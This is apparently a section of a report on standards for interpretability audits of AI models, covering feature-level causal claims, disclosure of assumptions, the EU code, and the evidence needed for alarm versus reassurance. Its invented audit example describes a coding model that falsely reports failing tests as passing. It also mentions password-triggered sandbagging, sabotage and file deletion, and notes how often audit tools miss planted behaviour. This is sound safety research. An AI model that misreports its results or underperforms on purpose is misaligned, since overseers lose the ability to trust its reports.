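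Joshi and colleagues consider claims at the third level largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Auditors are somewhat better placed, since they can rerun the same prompt with one value changed, which a doctor can't do with a patient. But rerunning doesn't establish which edit should count as "without the feature" or whether the result extends to other prompts.

A feature's label also depends on which texts were compared to choose it. If the honest texts in a test set are also the formal ones, the labels "honesty" and "formality" fit the feature equally well. Joshi and colleagues therefore recommend trying several sets of contrasting texts, including some that separate the two properties.

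To see how closely published wording follows the evidence, Joshi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 label 186 claims from 50 papers, with some human checking. The wording of 53.5% of the claims could suggest a higher level than the method supports. The figure falls to 47.0% if phrases such as "the circuit" count only as names. Seven language models labelled the same claims using fixed instructions, giving figures from 34.4% to 65.6%. The researchers warn against treating the result as evidence that the papers' findings are unreliable.

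The vocabulary is unsettled even within the paper. Its labelling instructions place "encodes" at the highest level, while its checklist for researchers places "X encodes Y" at the lowest. An auditor who writes that a model encodes deception can therefore expect readers to disagree about what the sentence means, and would do better to describe the test. The checklist's other questions are more useful. They cover what the researchers measured, which alternatives they haven't ruled out, what they varied, and where the claim stops applying.

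### Stating the assumptions

An audit should state the conditions its experiment depends on, however carefully it words its conclusion. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, borrow this practice from economics, where researchers who claim a causal effect normally state the conditions, called identification assumptions, under which their data would reveal it. Many dictionary studies assume that their features correspond to the units in which the model works, and aren't just one of many possible ways to divide up its activations. Researchers can measure the effect of steering very precisely without testing that assumption.

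Lin and Liu ask researchers to do five things:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is about cause or association.
2. Name the method that is supposed to establish the cause.
3. List the assumptions, with the reasons for believing each.
4. Test each core assumption, show how the conclusion changes without it, or say what result would count against it.
5. Discuss what would remain of the conclusion if the main assumptions failed.

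They examined ten well-known papers and found that none had a section on such assumptions. Six discussed some assumptions, and the other four discussed none. Five treated a score, such as how well a proposed mechanism reproduced the model's output, as support for a causal claim without stating what else had to be true, and three more did so in part. The remaining two, by Makelov and colleagues and by Canby and colleagues, distinguished the score from the causal claim, and both were critiques of causal methods.

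One person coded the ten papers, which Lin and Liu had chosen by hand, so the counts don't show how common the problem is. A follow-up on 30 papers also reports no dedicated sections, but its coders read only abstracts and basic details, so they couldn't tell whether the main text had such a section. The proposal doesn't depend on these counts. Its weak point is that researchers could paste in the same list of assumptions every time, as Lin and Liu acknowledge. The fourth requirement is the hardest to satisfy with stock phrases, because it calls for a test or for a result that would prove the researchers wrong.

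### A call for shared guidelines

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) begins with two peer-reviewed studies that explained the same behaviour of a small network in contradictory ways. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods had made them impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, failed experiments and criticisms, and gradually turn what they learn into guidelines. The paper lists common mistakes with a check for each, though it doesn't offer finished guidelines. The checks include running the method on a randomised model, looking for the same feature in several dictionaries, and deleting components in different combinations in case one compensates for another.

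Their worked example, an imaginary audit of a medical model, shows how a single choice of measure can invalidate an otherwise careful study. Researchers claim to have found the components that recognise signs of a heart attack. Their data, prompts and code pass every check, and the auditors can reproduce the main results. But the researchers measured only the probability of the word "urgent". Suppose an edit raises the probabilities of both "urgent" and "non-urgent" from 0.2 to 0.3. By the researchers' measure the edit had a large effect, but the model still favours neither answer. When the auditors compare the probabilities of the two answers, they find that several of the supposedly important components have little effect, and they reject the claim.

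### What the European code requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a code for developers of general-purpose AI, covers access to internal evidence but sets no test for claims about features. Developers who sign it must give evaluation teams and independent outside evaluators adequate access to a model, including its activations and gradients where appropriate. Signing is optional, since developers can show in other ways that they comply with the law, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The safety chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission.

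Evaluations under the code must be accurate in the test setting, informative about behaviour outside it, and reproducible. The code suggests showing accuracy by controlling for confounding variables, keeping test data out of training, and repeating evaluations under different conditions. An auditor could reasonably apply all of this to features. But the code doesn't distinguish a feature that fires during misconduct from one that contributes to it, and a developer could report either without breaking any specific rule.

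Lan and colleagues write that other regulation also tends to prescribe what an explanation must achieve and leave the method open. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisations that deploy it to interpret its output, but does not specify how.

### A graded standard

The standard below combines the three proposals and the experiments in earlier sections, and does not appear in this form in any of the sources. Each of the four claims has its own test, and an auditor who has passed one test may use only the wording in that test's row.

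| Claim | Test | Main controls | Wording after a pass | Meaning of a null result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Compare the feature's firing on held-out inputs with and without the behaviour | A search for obvious words; random directions; several sets of contrasting texts | "The feature fires more often when the model does X" | This feature is a poor detector here, though another may be a good one |
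| Control | Steer at several strengths and record the values reached | Equally strong pushes on matched features | "Pushing the feature to this value changes X" | These edits don't control X; others might |
| Sufficiency | Install natural values from inputs that show the behaviour | Values from other inputs without it; a swap of the whole activation | "Its natural value reproduces this share of the difference in X" | The feature isn't enough by itself, but X may still need it |
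| Use | Remove the natural value, or restore it after an earlier edit | Matched features; groups of features; a swap of the whole activation | "On these inputs, this share of the difference in X depends on the feature" | X doesn't measurably depend on it here, though a substitute may hide its role |

For every row, the auditor should commit to a plan before looking at the final data. The plan should specify the behaviour, layer, tokens, edit and measure. Che and Li made these choices on development data and then ran the tests on held-out data. They tested for sufficiency and use only where the behaviour clearly differed between the two kinds of unedited input, and reported no result for an edit that failed to produce the requested value. The plan should also state how many candidate features will be tested. If an auditor tests twenty idle features and accepts any result that chance would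 produce 5% of the time, on average one will pass.

Held-out inputs should differ in wording and subject, so that a feature like "cryptographic keys" can't pass by responding to a single word. Baseline features should fire about as often and as strongly as the suspect feature, since most randomly chosen features would be inactive.

A few unusual features can distort a comparison. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the average effect of deleting each of 50 top-ranked features in several models. In GPT-2, a group of features making up about 2% of the dictionary aligns with one dominant direction in the activations. Excluding this group from the ranking cut the average effect from 0.097 to 0.013 nats per prediction. In Gemma 2 9B, the average hardly changed. An auditor who finds that a suspicious feature has a large effect should therefore check whether it belongs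 to such a group.

Auditors should test groups of features as well as single features, to catch redundancy. They should also repeat the main test with a dictionary trained from another random seed, and compare the effects of the edits as well as the directions of the features. Working with image-recognition networks, Li (2026) deleted a feature and, separately, its closest match from a second dictionary (*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*). The two deletions had nearly the same effect for 12% to 70% of matched pairs, depending on the setting, and for none in two control conditions. If a result holds for a group in both dictionaries but not for any matched pair, the auditor should make the claim about the group.

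Calling a feature idle also requires evidence, and one failed test isn't enough. A removal strength of 0.05 with an interval from −0.20 to 0.30 is compatible with the feature accounting for nearly a third of the behaviour. The auditor needs a narrow interval around zero, evidence that the method detects a real effect at the same place, and a search for substitutes. Even then, the auditor can accurately say only that the feature had no effect above a stated size, at that layer and on those inputs.

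### An audit record from first sighting to final wording

This example is invented. A company has fine-tuned a model to write software, and auditors scan its transcripts for suspicious features. One feature, labelled "concealing a mistake", is unusually active in 20 transcripts. In nine of them, the model reports that its code passed the tests when it failed them. The auditors record a lead: "This feature fired in several transcripts that contain false test reports."

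The auditors then write 400 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task with failing tests, but one adds a tight deadline. The auditors use 200 pairs to choose the layer, the tokens and the candidate features, and they finalize the plan before running the other 200. On these held-out pairs, the model gives false reports on 20 ordinary prompts (10%) and 92 deadline prompts (46%), a natural contrast of 36 percentage points.

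The feature passes the test of association. On deadline prompts alone, it separates false reports from honest ones with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.62 for a search for words such as "error". Restricting the test to these prompts matters because the feature could otherwise score well by detecting the deadline.

The feature also passes the test of control, but only outside its natural range. It never exceeds 12 on the unedited prompts, and pushing it to 12 on ordinary prompts raises false reports only from 10% to 11%. Pushing it to 60 raises them to 55%, while equally strong pushes on matched features raise them to 14% on average.

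Next, the auditors swap natural values within each pair. The intervals treat the 36-point contrast as exact.

| Run on the held-out prompts (invented data) | False reports | Share of the contrast (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature installed in ordinary prompts | 13% | 0.08 (−0.04 to 0.20) |
| Feature removed from deadline prompts | 42% | 0.11 (−0.01 to 0.23) |
| Group of 12 installed in ordinary prompts | 21% | 0.31 (0.16 to 0.45) |
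| Group of 12 removed from deadline prompts | 24% | 0.61 (0.43 to 0.80) |
| Same group without the suspect feature, removed | 25% | 0.58 (0.40 to 0.77) |
| Matched groups of 12 removed, on average | 44% | 0.06 |
| Whole activation swapped in deadline prompts | 16% | 0.83 (0.63 to 1.03) |

Swapping the whole activation removes most of the contrast, so the relevant information is present at this layer and the method can detect it. The suspect feature contributes little of the contrast. Removing the feature changes 20 of the 200 answers, but 14 become honest and 6 become false, a net gain of only 8 honest answers.

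The group consists of the suspect feature and eleven others that the auditors selected on the development pairs. Removing all twelve eliminates 61% of the contrast, and removing only the other eleven eliminates about the same amount. If the suspect feature were a substitute for the others, removing it too should have made a larger difference. With a second dictionary, the same selection rule produces a different group. Removing that group eliminates 56% of the contrast, and the closest match to the suspect feature again has almost no effect.

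The auditors first drafted the headline "The model uses a concealment feature to hide failed tests". Their final wording was: "Under deadlines, the model reported success on 46% of held-out tasks with failing tests, compared with 10% without deadlines. Removing the natural values of twelve features at one layer eliminated about 61% of this increase. The feature labelled 'concealing a mistake' fired more on false reports and could cause them at five times its natural maximum. At natural values its contribution was small or absent, and probably below a quarter of the increase. The audit didn't cover other layers, longer sessions or other kinds of pressure."

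The false reports are equally serious under either wording, but the draft would have led the developers to a feature whose removal barely helps. It would also have said that the model intended to conceal something, based on a feature's label. The final wording does not say this about the group of twelve, because the swaps show that the behaviour depends on the group but do not show what the group represents.

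### Objections to the standard

Auditors don't need to run causal tests on every feature in a dictionary of a million. Doing so on 200 pairs, with one installation and one removal each, would take 400 million edited runs. The 400 unedited runs already provide the value of every feature on every prompt, and attribution can rank all the features with one backward pass per answer. Swapping the twenty best candidates then takes 8,000 runs. Swapping the whole activation first takes only 400 runs and shows whether a layer is worth searching.

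Screening by attribution reduces the number of causal tests, but it can miss a feature whose effect has levelled off. Auditors can therefore also test some features that have a strong association but low attribution, and report how many features they screened and how many they tested. If they can't run the causal tests, they can still publish the association, provided they describe it only as an association.

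A second objection is that an audit needs leads, and most leads would fail this standard. That is true, but the standard shouldn't apply to leads, which can be useful even if the model doesn't use the feature. Joshi and colleagues likewise say that their checklist isn't meant to discourage exploratory work. However, readers may mistake a lead for a finding if a later summary omits the word "possible". An audit record can prevent this by giving every feature a status, such as "lead" or "tested for use", that stays with the result whenever somebody quotes it.

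The hardest objection is that a feature may have an effect only under conditions nobody has tested. In the earlier formula, y = a + max(0, b − 5), feature b has no effect on y at 2 but does at 8, so auditors whose prompts never raise it above 2 would miss its effect. In a real network, a feature's effect can also depend on the rest of the prompt, as *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* found.

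More testing helps less than one might hope. Suppose that a feature affects the behaviour on a fraction p of inputs. The probability of seeing no effect on n randomly drawn inputs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If n random inputs show no effect, the auditors can be 95% confident that the feature matters on less than about 3/n of inputs. For 1,000 inputs, that is 0.3%, so a service that handles a million conversations a day could still have about 3,000 in which the feature matters. This holds only if the test inputs come from the same source as the real ones. A password that changes a model's behaviour, like the one in the UK sandbagging game, might never appear in a random sample of any practical size.

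The best way to answer this objection is to look for the exceptions directly. Auditors can run a large and varied body of text through the model, find the inputs on which the feature is strongest, and repeat the removal test there. For b, this would mean finding the prompts where it reaches 8. They should report the highest value they tested, so that a monitor can alert them if the feature exceeds it in deployment. These tests could still miss a trigger that depends on an unusual combination of features. The standard therefore still holds, but the objection limits what auditors can conclude from a null result. They can report that a feature was idle on the inputs they tested, but should avoid calling it harmless.

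Requiring proof of use need not delay an urgent warning, because a warning can describe a model's behaviour without giving its cause. If a model has deleted a user's files, the developers should restrict it before anyone works out which features were involved. Proof of use becomes necessary when the auditors explain why the model deleted the files, or when the developers rely on that explanation for a repair.

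The objection is still partly right when auditors find a suspicious feature but no misconduct yet. A feature for sabotage might fire repeatedly while a model works on a power grid, even though the model's output looks normal. Waiting for a complete set of swaps could then be reckless. Whether to act depends on how much harm a mistake would do, which differs greatly between a false alarm and a missed problem.

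### Different bars for alarm and reassurance

Suppose that investigating a possible problem costs 1 unit, and that missing a real one costs 50. If p is the probability that the problem is real, investigating is worthwhile when

50p > 1

or when p is above 2%. An association that survives basic controls may well raise the probability that far, even if the feature later proves to be idle. For an alarm that leads to closer inspection or a temporary restriction, the auditor therefore needs a credible lead and an honest description of it. A more damaging step, such as a public accusation of deception, has a higher cost if it is mistaken and needs correspondingly better evidence.

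The same 2% threshold makes reassurance much harder to justify, because the auditor now has to bring the probability below it. Suppose that it starts at 20%, and that a check never flags a sound model but misses a fraction m of real problems. After a clean result, the probability of a problem is

0.2m / (0.2m + 0.8)

The probability that a problem exists despite a clean result is below 2% only if the check's miss rate, m, is less than about 0.08. The best tool in AuditBench failed to identify the planted behaviour in 42% of runs. With that miss rate, the probability would be 9.5%, nearly five times the threshold. The costs and the starting probability are invented, but the calculation shows why a clean result means little until auditors know how often the method misses problems of the same kind.

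The European code doesn't concern features, but it similarly requires less evidence for reporting an incident than for putting a model on the market. Developers who sign it must send an initial report on a serious incident even if they only suspect, with reasonable likelihood, that their model led to the harm. The deadline is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days for a death. To put a model on the market, they must justify in detail why its risks are acceptable, include a safety margin, and describe foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail.

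Auditors could adopt the same division for internal evidence. They shouldn't conclude that a model is safe because one suspicious feature is idle, since this rules out only one explanation for the behaviour. They also shouldn't conclude it because a feature disappeared after retraining. They should test the behaviour on new inputs, including inputs designed to provoke it, and show that their methods can find a similar problem planted in a similar model. They should also state which changes to the model or its use would require a repeat audit.
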